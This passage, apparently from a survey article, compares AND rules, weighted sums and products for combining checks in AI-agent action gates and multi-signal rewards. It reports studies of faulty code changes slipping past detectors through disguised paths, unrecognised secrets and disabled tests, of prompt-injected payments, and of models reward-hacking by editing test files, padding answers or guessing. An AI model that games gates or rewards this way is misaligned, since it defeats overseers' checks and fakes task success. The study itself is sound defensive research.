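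The most detailed comparison is by Yocarini (2019), in *Testing in Higher Education*. She based her simulations on the grades of about 800 first-year psychology students in Rotterdam, where grades run from 1 to 10. She varied the number of tests, their reliability, the correlation between them and the number of retakes, which gave 144 combinations. For each, she simulated 500 groups of 2,000 students. The table shows her average results for a required grade of 6.0, including those for two mixed rules that require a minimum grade as well as the average.

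| Rule | Competent students who fail | Unqualified students who pass | All wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 6.0 | 3% | 55% | 14% |
| Average of 6.0, no grade below 4.0 | 12% | 41% | 18% |
| Average of 6.0, no grade below 5.0 | 25% | 29% | 25% |
| At least 6.0 on every test | 37% | 14% | 17% |

Requiring 6.0 on every test failed twelve times as many competent students as requiring an average of 6.0, but it passed far fewer unqualified ones. The mixed rules, which resemble a gate that adds floors to an average, wrongly failed steadily more students as the floor rose. Which rule made fewer errors overall depended on the required grade. At 5.5, the average rule misclassified about 6 percent of students and the every-test rule about 24 percent. At 6.5, the average rule misclassified 23 percent and the every-test rule 10 percent.

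Yocarini judges each rule against the decision it would make with error-free grades, so "competent" means something different in each row of the table. The table shows how accurately each rule applies its own standard, but not which standard is right. Of the students who passed the joint requirement at 6.0, only 55 percent would have passed with error-free grades, because few students truly deserved at least 6.0 on every test.

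Yocarini also cites a 2012 study of Dutch secondary-school examinations by Van Rijn, Béguin and Verstralen, which found that adding requirements on individual subjects caused more misclassification than adding a condition on several subjects combined. Yocarini cites Chester's 2003 conclusion that the choice of measures is as important as the rule for combining them. Yocarini's simulations support this, since more reliable and more strongly correlated tests improved the decisions and narrowed the gap between the rules.

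In 1962, Frederic Lord showed that separate cutoffs are not the best rule for scores that contain errors, even when the requirement is a minimum true score on each factor. Suppose two factors both need a true score of 0.5, and the measurements have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. Separate cutoffs at 0.5 would refuse an action that measures 0.48 and 0.90 but allow one that measures 0.52 and 0.52. If nothing else is known about the true scores, the refused action has about a 42 percent chance of meeting both requirements, while the allowed action has about a 34 percent chance.

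This is the best argument for multiplying. The 42 and 34 percent figures are each the product of the chances that each true score is high enough. A gate that converts each measurement into such a chance and multiplies the chances handles measurement error better than a set of hard cutoffs, provided the errors and the true scores are independent. Multiplying the raw measurements is not equivalent, although it ranks the two actions the same way in this example.

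#### Real examinations and the effect of retakes

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, applied Douglas and Mislevy's method to 147 medical students in Heidelberg who had to pass two written exams and a practical one. They estimated that 3.5 percent of competent students would fail at least one exam and 17 percent of unqualified students would pass all three. Because only 2.3 percent of the students were unqualified, just 36 percent of those who failed deserved to. Similarly, if nearly all the actions proposed to a gate were good, most of its refusals would be wrong even if each check was fairly accurate.

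Heidelberg allowed two retakes of each part. Assuming students' knowledge didn't change between attempts, Möltner and colleagues estimated that the retakes cut wrongful failures from 3.5 to 0.23 percent but let 53 percent of unqualified students pass. Yocarini found the same trade-off, even though her simulated students improved slightly before each retake.

An agent that can resubmit a refused action gets a similar advantage if the gate's scores vary between runs. In the near-threshold example above, the product gate with independent errors allowed the bad action 27 percent of the time. With three attempts and fresh errors each time, the bad action would have a 60 percent chance of passing at least once. The chance that the gate refuses the good action all three times would fall below 2 percent. Averaging the scores from all attempts would reduce the errors without giving the agent an advantage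 for resubmitting.

Two other studies of medical examinations support the same conclusion but are harder to interpret. Onishi (2018) analyzed 251 doctors' results on the Japanese certification examination in family medicine, which has four parts. The reliability was 0.33 when doctors had to pass every part and 0.86 when the scores were combined. However, the 0.33 measures the consistency of pass/fail decisions beyond chance, while the 0.86 measures the reliability of the combined score, so the gap between them overstates how much the two rules differ in reliability.

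*Development and validation of a simulation-based assessment of operative competence* reports on 13 trainee surgeons who performed eight simulated operations. Nine passed on the total score, and nine passed when they also had to pass at least half of the operations. Only one passed all eight. A joint requirement can therefore leave the number of passes unchanged or reduce it sharply, depending on how many parts must be passed. With 13 trainees and no independent measure of their skill, the study can't show how many of the extra failures would have been wrong.

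### When an extra factor stops paying for itself

Supporters of joint requirements can reply that a false refusal does little harm compared with a payment to a fraudster or a deleted database. Medical educators often reason similarly. According to *Investigating assessment standards and fixed passing marks in dental undergraduate finals*, many strongly believe that students should have to pass every paper, although combined scores tend to be more reliable. The reply is sound if the difference in harm is large enough, and each added factor means the difference must be larger.

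Suppose a gate allows 1,000 actions, of which 990 are good and 10 are bad. Each new factor wrongly refuses 5 percent of the good actions that reach it and stops half of the bad ones. The last column shows the number of good actions refused per bad action stopped. A new factor reduces total harm only if one bad action does more harm than that many false refusals.

| Added factor | Good actions refused | Bad actions stopped | Break-even cost of a bad action, in false refusals |
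|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 49.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 2nd | 47.0 | 2.5 | 19 |
| 3rd | 44.7 | 1.25 | 36 |
| 4th | 42.4 | 0.63 | 68 |
| 5th | 40.3 | 0.31 | 129 |

If a bad action does as much harm as 100 false refusals, the first four factors are worth adding and the fifth is not. Together, those four refuse 184 good actions and stop about nine bad ones. Even the first factor might not be worth adding for a refundable $20 payment, but all five probably would be for an irreversible transfer of the company's savings. The same list of factors is therefore unlikely to suit every kind of action.

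The calculation assumes that each factor catches half of what the earlier ones missed. If the second factor shares a weakness with the first, it might catch only 5 percent of the remaining bad actions. Its break-even point would then be 188 false refusals instead of 19, and it wouldn't be worth adding. An exact duplicate would add no false refusals, because it would refuse and allow the same actions as the original. The worst addition is a factor that misses the same bad actions as another but makes its own random mistakes, as a second run of the same language model might.

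Costs also determine the threshold if the product is a true probability. Let C be the cost of allowing a bad action and R the cost of refusing a good one. If all the conditions hold with probability p, allowing the action has an expected cost of (1 − p)C and refusing it has an expected cost of pR. The gate should allow the action if

p ≥ C / (C + R)

A threshold of 0.5 therefore treats the two mistakes as equally bad. If a bad action is 100 times as bad as a false refusal, θ should be 0.99, and three equal factors would each have to score about 0.997. Scores that are typically off by 10 percent aren't precise enough for this. A designer who sets θ = 0.5 and argues that false refusals hardly matter is either inconsistent or not treating the product as a probability.

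Making false refusals less harmful can justify more factors. Suppose a person reviews refused actions, quickly approving the good ones and still stopping the bad ones, so that a false refusal does a tenth as much harm as before. A bad action is then as harmful as 1,000 false refusals, and adding eight factors would be worthwhile instead of four. By the eighth factor, however, about a third of the good actions would be waiting for approval, and the calculation depends on the person reviewing all of them as carefully as the first.

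## Tests of gates for AI agents on constructed cases

The previous section's examples used hypothetical error rates. In 2026, several researchers measured real ones by writing proposed actions with known faults, running them through gates and counting the mistakes. Nearly all of these gates use a logical AND. The most informative test compares an AND rule with a weighted sum on the same cases.

### Three rules on the same 174 cases

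Zabolotnii designed the Runtime Assurance Contract, which sets out how an AI agent's authority should change as evidence about its task changes. It has six parts:

- which actions the agent may take, which need review and which it may not take
- which models or tools are eligible for each task
- what happens after each output, such as retrying, asking a person or stopping
- who reviews actions, by what deadline and with how much capacity
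- what the system must record
- which mandatory checks apply.

Each mandatory check returns pass, fail or unknown, and the agent may act only if every check passes. For example, an agent preparing a medication order from an outdated medication list must first refresh the list, and a qualified clinician must then approve the order. If no clinician is available before the deadline, the system defers or stops the order.

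Zabolotnii tested only a small part of this design, on file changes proposed by a coding agent. Three detectors checked for changes outside the permitted files, embedded secrets such as passwords, and weakened software tests. Of the 174 cases, 87 had a planted fault and 87 were matched controls. The gate was supposed to block 63 of the faulty changes and send the other 24 to a person.

The AND rule refused a change if any detector fired. The weighted sum used the same detectors, with the weights (0.45, 0.30 and 0.25) and refusal threshold (0.6) from TypeSafe's published example. The protocol check used only the declared file path and the format of the change. The table also includes the best weighted sum that Zabolotnii could find in hindsight. Where two numbers appear, they are from before and after the detectors were revised.

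| Mistake | AND rule | Weighted sum, published settings | Weighted sum, tuned | Protocol check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted a change it should have blocked (of 63) | 0 | 56 | 0 | 38 |
| Admitted a change that needed review (of 24) | 7, then 0 | 24 | 7, then 0 | 24 |
| Refused a harmless change (of 87) | 3, then 2 | 0 | 3, then 2 | 0 |

At the published settings, no detector could cause a refusal alone, because the largest weight, 0.45, was below the refusal threshold. The seven faulty changes this rule stopped each set off two detectors, whose weights totaled 0.70. The tuned sum had a refusal threshold of 0.05, so any one detector could cause a refusal, and its decisions matched those of the AND rule in every case. This satisfies the condition on the smallest weight derived in an earlier section.

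The test therefore shows how badly one published configuration performs, but not that weighted sums do worse in general. Zabolotnii's first run included only the published settings, which made the weighted sum look worse in general. A wider search of weights and thresholds corrected that impression. The protocol check was also deliberately simple and never opened a file, so its results don't describe permission systems in general.

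An earlier version of the study reported 280 cases, but an internal review found that most were near-copies. Some classes repeated one template twenty times, and each class had only one control. Zabolotnii rebuilt the set so that every case used a different mechanism and had its own control. In the first run on the new set, the detectors missed seven ways of moving or disabling tests. After Zabolotnii revised the detectors, the AND rule stopped all seven. But this retest used the same cases that had exposed the gaps, so it is weak evidence that the rule would stop new faults.

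### Faults that no detector recognizes

To get a fairer estimate, Zabolotnii had OpenAI's Codex write 124 new cases, 79 with faulty changes and 45 with harmless ones. Codex received the policy and a public description of the three checks, but didn't see the detectors or the earlier cases. The AND rule admitted 35 of the 79 faulty changes and refused one harmless change. The tuned weighted sum admitted the same 35 faulty changes, and the sum with the published settings admitted 78.

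Zabolotnii then examined each of the 35. Two got through because of an error in the test setup, and the gate refused them once that was fixed. Another 17 were outside what the detectors were meant to catch. Eleven of these contained obviously fake credentials, and six weakened tests in a way that a separate check was supposed to detect. Without those 17, the gate admitted 16 of 62 faulty changes, or 26 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 17 to 38 percent. Of the 16, one disguised a file path, seven contained secrets in forms the scanner didn't recognize, and eight switched off tests in different ways. The exclusions are reasonable, but the gate's designer made them after seeing the results. If the 17 count as misses, the rate is 33 of 79, or 42 percent.

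No combining rule could have stopped these changes without also stopping harmless ones, because a combining rule uses only the detectors' outputs. If a faulty change and a harmless change both set off no detector, any combining rule, whether an AND rule, a weighted sum, a minimum or a product, must accept both or refuse both.

Graded scores could help a little if several detectors respond weakly to a fault, since several slightly low scores can multiply to a product below the threshold. Zabolotnii's detectors return only 0 or 1, so they can't show whether this happens in practice. A product also can't catch a fault that no detector responds to. In the simulation in Besanson's *One Gate Is Not Enough*, two kinds of wrong but plausible value were outside every gate's coverage, and all 329 such values in one run passed the combined gates.

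Improving the detectors can make a large difference. In *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, Beno (2026) tested a gate developed by Beno's company, Agent Approve, on 2,643 constructed tool calls. A decision model, which returns probabilities instead of text, scored each call against 23 rules, such as one against permanently deleting data. The gate applied a separate cutoff to each probability and interrupted the agent if any reached 0.5.

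When each rule had only a one-sentence definition, the eight leading models detected 85 to 90 percent of the hazards but interrupted 12 to 32 percent of harmless actions. Adding examples and counterexamples to the definitions raised detection for all 23 models tested. For Jev 1.14, TypeSafe's model, detection rose from 89.3 to 98.2 percent, and interruptions fell from 77 to 12 of 252 harmless actions. On scenarios written later, its interruptions fell from 15 to 4 of 60. The combining rule and the cutoff stayed the same throughout. Clearer rules reduced both missed hazards and needless interruptions, whereas moving the cutoff would have reduced one while increasing the other.

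Beno's results also show how false alarms add up. With short definitions, Jev wrongly matched an average of 2.49 percent of the rules that didn't apply. If these errors were independent and equally common on harmless actions, 23 rules would interrupt about 44 percent of those actions. The actual figure was 31 percent. Overlapping errors would explain part of the gap, but the 2.49 percent also includes errors on hazardous actions, which may have been harder to judge than harmless ones.

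Some failures occurred because the gate read only the beginning of a long command and couldn't score the rest. When Beno cut off actions longer than 16 kibibytes, ten models that had detected every hazard in the full versions all detected only 65.2 percent. Only 20 actions were that long, but the identical drop suggests that changing models wouldn't have helped.

### Approvals that go out of date

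A gate can also fail because its scores describe an earlier version of the action. Zabolotnii wrote 18 sequences of events in which the context, the rules or the action might change after an approval. The full contract gave the expected result in all 18. An AND rule that used only the current checks did so in 12, a version that kept accepting old approvals after a change in 13, and one that treated a reviewer as always available in 16. Because Zabolotnii wrote both the sequences and the expected results, the tests show whether the software follows its specification but don't measure how reliable it would be in use.

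A later test separated these roles. Zabolotnii froze the policy and the software before a separate language-model session wrote 24 episodes containing 72 attempts to merge code into a protected project. Two sessions of GPT-6 Sol, an OpenAI model, labeled every attempt without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed on all 72, labeling 30 to allow, 30 to review and 12 to block.

The contract matched every label, but so did a separately written baseline that tracked the same approvals, versions, deadlines and reviewer capacity. The test therefore gives no evidence that the contract is better than ordinary software that keeps the same records. The two judges were the same model reading the same policy, so they could have made the same mistakes. No attempt led to a deferral, so the test did not cover what happens when no reviewer is available.

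#### Corrections that change other scores

Besanson studied a case in which the gate itself makes an approval out of date. His data check can replace a wrong unit cost with a trusted one instead of refusing the purchase. This changes the order's value, which the authority and budget checks also use. In one example, the agent's limit was 35.54, and correcting the cost raised the order's value from 31.06 to 40.02. A gate that checked authority only before the correction would approve an order above the limit.

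Besanson placed the limit between the two values to produce such conflicts. In one run of 10,164 decisions, checking everything once let through 239 purchases that broke a limit when executed. When the gate applied the correction and then repeated every check on the corrected purchase, no violations occurred in any of 30 runs. It also refused no purchase that had clean data and was within its authority and budget. The 239 depends on how Besanson built the scenario, so it doesn't indicate how common the problem is in real systems.

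A product gate has the same weakness. Suppose a supplier payment scores 0.9 for authority, 0.6 for evidence and 0.95 for reversibility, which gives 0.513. The evidence score is low because the payment is smaller than the invoice amount. The evidence check corrects the amount, and its score rises to 0.95. If the gate updates only that score, the product becomes 0.812. But the agent's authority to pay the larger amount may be weaker. If that lowers the authority score to 0.5, the true product is 0.451, which the gate should refuse at θ = 0.5. The outdated authority score makes the product 80 percent too high.

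After any correction, the gate should recompute every factor on the exact action that will run. A designer with a list of the factors a correction affects could recompute only those, but Besanson recommends repeating all the checks if the list is incomplete or may change. His proof that this is safe assumes that corrections stop after one round and nothing changes between the final check and the action.

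#### When the order of corrections matters

In a second workflow, Besanson let the budget check make corrections too, by cutting an order to the largest quantity that fits the budget. He applied the two corrections in both sequences to 243 combinations of quantity, costs and budgets. The sequence changed the outcome in 86 of them, and in 150 of a further 200 combinations chosen at random.

For example, an agent might propose buying 100 units at a recorded cost of 1 each, when the true cost is 2 and the budget is 120. If the gate corrects the cost first, the order comes to 200 and the gate cuts it to 60 units. If the gate checks the budget first, the order comes to 100 and the gate leaves the quantity alone. Correcting the unit cost afterwards puts the order over budget. Repeating all the checks would catch this mistake, but the gate would refuse an order that it could have reduced.

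Final checks don't catch every problem caused by the sequence of corrections. If the recorded unit cost is 2 and the true cost is 1, checking the budget first cuts the order to 60 units. Correcting the cost first would have allowed all 100. Both orders are within the budget, so both would pass a final check. Besanson concludes that the sequence of corrections is part of the policy and that the organization should record and version it.

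Corrections can also spread errors to later decisions. The data check takes its trusted values from records it has already admitted, including any bad records it missed. In the daily purchasing simulation, it used a value from a bad record as a correction an average of 14.7 times per run. When a value had to appear consistently three times before the gate trusted it, the average fell to 0.2.

### One score for two different questions

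The supplier payment has separate scores for authority and evidence, but some gates for AI agents use a single score to decide whether an action looks like an attack. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) tested one such score in *Influence Is Not Authority*. It estimates how much the user's request and outside content each contributed to a proposed action by removing each source in turn. An action that depends mostly on outside content looks more like an attack, since attackers often hide instructions in web pages or documents that an agent reads.

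Legitimate actions can also depend on outside content. If a user asks an agent to pay Alice, the agent may have to look up her account number. Ahad and colleagues built 24 sets of matched cases in which the authorized action stayed the same, but the required detail came either from the user or from a legitimate tool. They also included unauthorized versions, such as a payment to someone else. Two language models, Llama and Gemma, supplied the scores.

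Taking the detail from a tool made the authorized action score as more like an attack in all 24 sets with both models. With Llama, this harmless change worsened the score by 1.18 on average, while an unauthorized action scored only 0.53 worse than an authorized one that used the tool. The score contains information about attacks, but where a detail came from affects it more than whether the user authorized the action.

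Ahad and colleagues then tried every threshold that could change a verdict, and none separated the authorized actions from the unauthorized ones. The best threshold that flagged no authorized actions caught 12 of the 48 unauthorized actions with Llama and 18 with Gemma. A threshold of zero caught 36 unauthorized actions with Llama but also flagged 30 of the 48 authorized ones. With Gemma, it caught 44 unauthorized actions and flagged 35 authorized ones. The test covered one kind of score on a small set of constructed cases, so it doesn't rule out a better single score. It does support measuring authority separately, because adjusting the threshold couldn't recover a distinction that the score represented poorly.

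A second check helps only if unauthorized calls reach it. AttriGuard, another system in the study, first compares a proposed call with the one the agent would make if outside content had less influence. An exact match passes automatically, and most other calls go to a second review. A call can therefore get through by passing either stage, which is closer to a logical OR than to an AND. The review blocked 85 percent of the unauthorized calls it received and 66 percent of the authorized ones, but 57.5 percent of unauthorized calls passed automatically, compared with 29.2 percent of authorized calls. Overall, AttriGuard blocked 36.3 percent of unauthorized calls and 47.1 percent of authorized ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

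### What happens when the agent keeps working

In most of these tests, a case ends when the gate gives a verdict. A real agent may try something else after a refusal, so the gate's effect also depends on what the agent does next. Ahad and colleagues ran AttriGuard on 14 tasks, five times in each condition. When outside text contradicted the user, AttriGuard reduced the rate of unauthorized outcomes from 24.3 to 2.9 percent. In 12 of the 13 cases where it blocked an unauthorized action, the agent went on to complete the authorized one. In the nine cases where it wrongly blocked an authorized action, the agent never completed the user's request.

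Yu, Kim and Choi (2026), in *NOMOS*, tested an AND gate on simulated customer-service agents. A language model translated a company's written policy into rules, and the gate blocked any tool call that broke one. Without the gate, 234 of 353 calls that would change an airline's records violated the policy, compared with 3 of 116 with the gate. In the retail version, the violation rate fell from 30.8 to 6.9 percent.

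The rules themselves needed testing. One early rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before using any tool, including the authentication tools, so the agent could never start. In another domain that Yu and colleagues used for development, a rule refused 95.9 percent of the calls it governed in runs where the agent had completed its task correctly. They found this by replaying recorded conversations through the gate before using it. A team could also replay correct runs through a product gate to measure its false refusals.

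On simulated banking tasks with hidden attacks, the gate reduced the attack success rate from 46.5 percent to zero. Success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent, though with only 16 tasks that drop is uncertain. One rule allowed payments only to accounts the user had named or already paid. It blocked every payment to the attacker's account, but it also blocked payment of a legitimate bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. In 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent sent the attacker's payment to someone the user had paid before, which the policy allowed.

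### The missing test of a graded product

None of these studies compares a graded product with another rule on the same proposed actions. Zabolotnii's results apply to a product only because his detectors return 0 or 1, which makes the product equivalent to an AND rule. They don't show how a product would handle scores such as 0.6 or 0.9. The original gate is private, so other researchers can't rerun that test with different signals.

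The gate in *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (Nipu, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a graded product. It scores an agent on five layers of trust, beginning with factual reliability. If one layer depends on another with a score of t, the gate multiplies the dependent layer's score by 1 − c(1 − t), where c is the strength of the dependence. When c is 1, the multiplier is t. The gate then combines the five adjusted scores with a mean that stays close to the lowest one, and it also applies separate cutoffs.

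In a simulation, an agent kept behaving agreeably while its factual reliability collapsed. The gate withdrew the agent's permissions after 3.1 interactions on average, whereas a gate that used only the behavior score would never have withdrawn them. Some of that speed may come from a narrow margin between an honest agent's score and the threshold. If the other four layers depend entirely on factual reliability and all five have equal weight, an honest agent that passes 90 percent of its checks would settle at about 0.58, just above the threshold of 0.55. Nipu and colleagues don't report how often honest agents lost permissions, and they don't compare their formula with a plain product, a minimum or an average.

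Bousetouane compared a geometric mean with an average, but for deciding whether to release whole agents. Based on the listed scores, the two formulas differ on only one of the 32 possible pairs of a failing and a passing configuration. In that pair, the average ranks the failing configuration higher, while the geometric mean gives both a score of 80.00.

A gate can also be tested on past failures. Ethical Alpha Audit's *When documented AI failures meet a frozen non-compensatory gate set* (2026), a study self-published on Walter C. Brown's website, did this for twelve AI systems that failed between 2014 and 2021. It scored public evidence about each system and applied five separate requirements, including safety, bias and traceability. The gate rejected eleven of the twelve failed systems and approved all twelve medical devices used as controls. A score that let high marks offset low ones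 would have approved two of the eleven, with totals of 0.57 and 0.51 against a threshold of 0.50.

This is weak evidence that the gate would have prevented those failures. Of the 64 sources, 60 dated from after the incidents, and 28.3 percent of the encoded values were imputed. The cases were a convenience sample, and each requirement applied to a whole system instead of a single action. Both compensated totals were close to the threshold, so a slightly stricter threshold would have rejected those two systems as well.

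Beno's constructed tool calls could support a more direct test, because the dataset is public and the models return a graded probability for every rule. A researcher could subtract each risk from 1 to get a score, multiply the scores, and compare the product with the separate cutoffs. The threshold would need care, because a product gate with θ = 0.5 would refuse a harmless action with a risk of just 0.03 on each of the 23 rules, for a product of 0.496. A fair comparison would set both methods to refuse the same share of harmless actions, then count how many hazardous ones each let through.

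## Training experiments that combine several reward signals

None of the tests in the previous section trained an agent to get past the gate. Reinforcement learning does something similar. A language model writes several responses to a prompt, a scoring system gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of response more likely. After hundreds or thousands of rounds, the model has often found unforeseen shortcuts. Few applicants at a gate get that many attempts, so training tests a combining rule harder than most applicants would. The test is indirect, though, because training pushes the model toward the highest score it can get, whereas an applicant only has to reach θ.

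A reward model learns from people's choices between responses to predict which response they would prefer. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving what the reward is meant to measure, and single-factor gaming is one form of it.

### Adding the logarithms of probabilities

Suppose a developer wants responses that are both helpful and harmless, and has a reward model for each. The usual method adds the two raw scores, perhaps with weights. Raw scores have no upper limit, so a very high harmlessness score can make up for a low helpfulness score.

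Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, convert each score into a probability before combining them. They choose a reference response that is good enough, subtract its score from the new response's score to get z, and apply the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ). The result, p, is the estimated probability that people would prefer the new response to the reference. They then add the logarithms:

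log p₁ + log p₂ = log (p₁ × p₂)

The sum therefore ranks responses by the product of their helpfulness and harmlessness probabilities. If the two judgments are independent for a given response, that product is the probability that the response is both helpful and harmless. The table gives a worked example from the paper.

| Response | p₁ | p₂ | Sum of raw scores | Product of probabilities | Sum of logarithms |
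|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.20 + 2.20 = 4.39 | 0.81 | −0.21 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.99 | −0.20 + 4.60 = 4.39 | 0.45 | −0.81 |

Plain addition gives the two responses the same score. Training on the transformed scores would multiply the ratio of A's probability to B's by about 1.8.

Adding the raw scores also multiplies the odds, because each raw score, measured from the reference, is the logarithm of the odds p / (1 − p). The product of the odds is 81 for both responses. Since odds have no upper limit and a probability cannot exceed 1, the example illustrates the effect of capping each factor more than the difference between adding and multiplying. The FACET score in an earlier section did not cap its factors.

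Wang and colleagues trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with each method. For plain addition, they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best result. They counted a response as a win if a larger reward model scored it above the original model's median for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Training with the transformed scores produced more wins, and the gap became much larger when training moved the model far from its starting point, because plain addition then led to reward hacking. This measure favors the product somewhat, since a win requires both properties.

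Wang and colleagues also tested a version without training, which is closer to a gate. They sampled up to 191 responses from a model and kept the one with the highest combined score. The transformed scores also gave better results here. Because this setting involves little reward hacking, they attribute the gain mainly to the joint requirement.

The results depend heavily on the reference response. Training for helpfulness went worse with a reference score of zero for every prompt than with raw scores. A product of probabilities, like a product of grades, needs a meaningful scale.

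### Ensembles of reward models

In 2023, two groups tested taking the minimum and the average of scores from ensembles, which are sets of reward models that all score the same quality. Their results concern scoring errors, not whether a high score on one factor can offset a low score on another, and neither group tried multiplying the scores.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. A much larger reward model stood in for human judges. In one version, they deliberately mislabeled a quarter of the training examples because human raters often disagree at about that rate.

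The researchers then picked the best of up to 12,500 responses by the ensemble's score. With the mislabeled data, picking by the average score eventually led to worse responses as the number of candidates grew, but picking by the lowest of the five scores did not. Every ensemble method beat a single reward model, by up to about 75 percent with mislabeled data and 30 percent without. In reinforcement learning, using the lowest score reduced reward hacking but prevented it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

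Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, got less favorable results using human preference data. Taking the lowest score from several reward models worked slightly worse overall than the other ways of combining scores. On a summarization task, responses chosen by a single reward model beat the original model's 85.3 percent of the time. Averaging five reward models that differed only in their final training raised this to 87.3 percent, and averaging five with separate pretraining raised it to 90 percent.

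The ensembles did not stop several kinds of reward hacking. Only about 8 percent of the human-rated answers were lists, but after training about half of the model's answers were. Summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble overrated these habits, so both the lowest score and the average were too high, and a product would have been too. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) later proved in general that adding members removes independent errors, but an ensemble with a shared bias converges on the biased reward.

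### Rubrics with vetoes

Many developers now train on rubrics, which are checklists that a judge model applies to each response. Most still add up the results, according to *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026).

In an early exception, *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, Huang, Zhuang and colleagues at Ant Group (2025) built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics and let some items act as vetoes, so that failing one cancels the reward from all the others. They wrote one rubric against reward hacking after looking through early training runs for responses with suspiciously high rewards and sorting the tricks they found into types. With this rubric, they could train for longer without the sudden jumps in reward that had ruined earlier runs.

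Their model, based on Qwen3-30B-A3B, raised the average on seven benchmarks from 65.29 to 70.50. That gain reflects the whole system, including its data selection and staged training, so it doesn't show how much the vetoes contributed. The model's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 83.55 to 81.70. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that the same model, tested separately, improved on open-ended writing but declined on IFEval and a similar benchmark, IFBench.

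*CARE* (2026) gives a veto of this kind as a formula. It multiplies the ordinary rubric score by a series of anti-hacking checks, each worth 0 or 1:

reward = rubric score × s₁ × s₂ × … × sₘ

The reward is zero if any check fails and equals the rubric score if all of them pass. Within the rubric, a high score on one item can still offset a low score on another. Gates that add separate cutoffs to an average have the same structure.

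### Sums, products and minimums compared

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, with a plain sum as the reward, and measuring the results in two ways. Coverage is the score on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

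| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of all criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria in groups, each group all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with everything in one group | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score for the whole checklist | 36.7 | 34.9 |

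With the reward signals summed, the model learned to collect easy points. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", it replied with 10,900 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for the case. Halving the maximum answer length barely improved appropriateness, so length alone doesn't explain the drop.

Grouping the same criteria recovered about a third of the loss. But a single overall score from the judge, with no explicit joint requirement, did as well as the best grouped version, and partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing credit. The experiment is therefore good evidence against scoring each criterion separately and adding the results, but weak evidence for a logical AND. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* explicitly does not claim that strict conjunction is better. Every version remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness.

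Edits to the untrained model's answers show which behavior each reward encourages. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the sum by 7.3 points but lowered the grouped reward by 0.3, so grouping the criteria removed the reward for this kind of filler. Grouping did almost nothing to protect the most important advice. Deleting that advice lowered the sum by 0.9 and the grouped reward by 0.8, while a harmless paraphrase could shift either by about 1.

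#### A product that stopped cheating

*Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) compares multiplying two reward signals with adding them. The first signal is 1 if a response passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The second comes from another model, called a discriminator, which estimates the probability that the response came from a set of example solutions rather than from the model in training. The discriminator keeps learning during training, so tricks become easier to detect as they become more common.

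The experiment used arithmetic puzzles that Qwen2.5-3B could solve honestly or pass by editing the test file. With the product as the reward, the model cheated in 1 percent of its solutions, and its true accuracy rose from 20 to 60 percent. Training on the test results alone led to cheating rates above 96 percent, even with penalties for moving away from the original model. This comparison shows that the discriminator helped, but it doesn't show that multiplication did.

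To test whether multiplying the two signals mattered, Damani and colleagues also tried adding them. The product did far better than the sum on the puzzles and about equally well on a bug-fixing task. A hypothetical example shows why the puzzles differ. Suppose passing the tests scores 1 and failing scores 0, while the discriminator gives an honest attempt 0.6 and an edited test file 0.05. With a sum, an honest success earns 1.6, cheating earns 1.05 and an honest failure earns 0.6, so a model that often fails does better by cheating. With a product, an honest success earns 0.6, cheating earns 0.05 and failure earns 0. In bug fixing, both signals were already higher for small, correct edits, so the model had less to gain from raising one at the expense of the other.

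#### A product that made the model worse

The strongest evidence against multiplying the signals comes from *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with one signal for a correct answer and a second for something easier. In the first setting, the second signal rewarded responses shorter than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). In the other, it rewarded negative answers, which was a deliberate flaw because only about 5 percent of the correct answers were negative.

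One rule took the minimum of the two signals, which equals their product because both signals are 0 or 1. The table shows the share of new problems that each model solved in at least one of four attempts.

| Reward | Brief, 1.7B model | Brief, 4B model | Negative, 1.7B model | Negative, 4B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 14% | 8% | 14% | 8% |
| Correctness only | 48% | 63% | 48% | 63% |
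| Average of the two | 14% | 22% | 3% | 4% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 20% | 21% | 4% | 62% |
| Minimum (same as product) | 14% | 22% | 39% | 5% |
| Gate with partial credit | 45% | 58% | 49% | 63% |

With the brevity signal, the product did no better than the average. Both models ended up giving only a guess, about nine tokens long. A lucky guess earned the full reward, while a careful solution longer than 200 tokens earned nothing. With the negative-answer signal, the product could reward a correct answer on only 5% of the problems.

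Li and colleagues propose a different formula, shown in the last row. With C for correctness and S for the second signal, the version they tested is

reward = C × (1 + S) / 2

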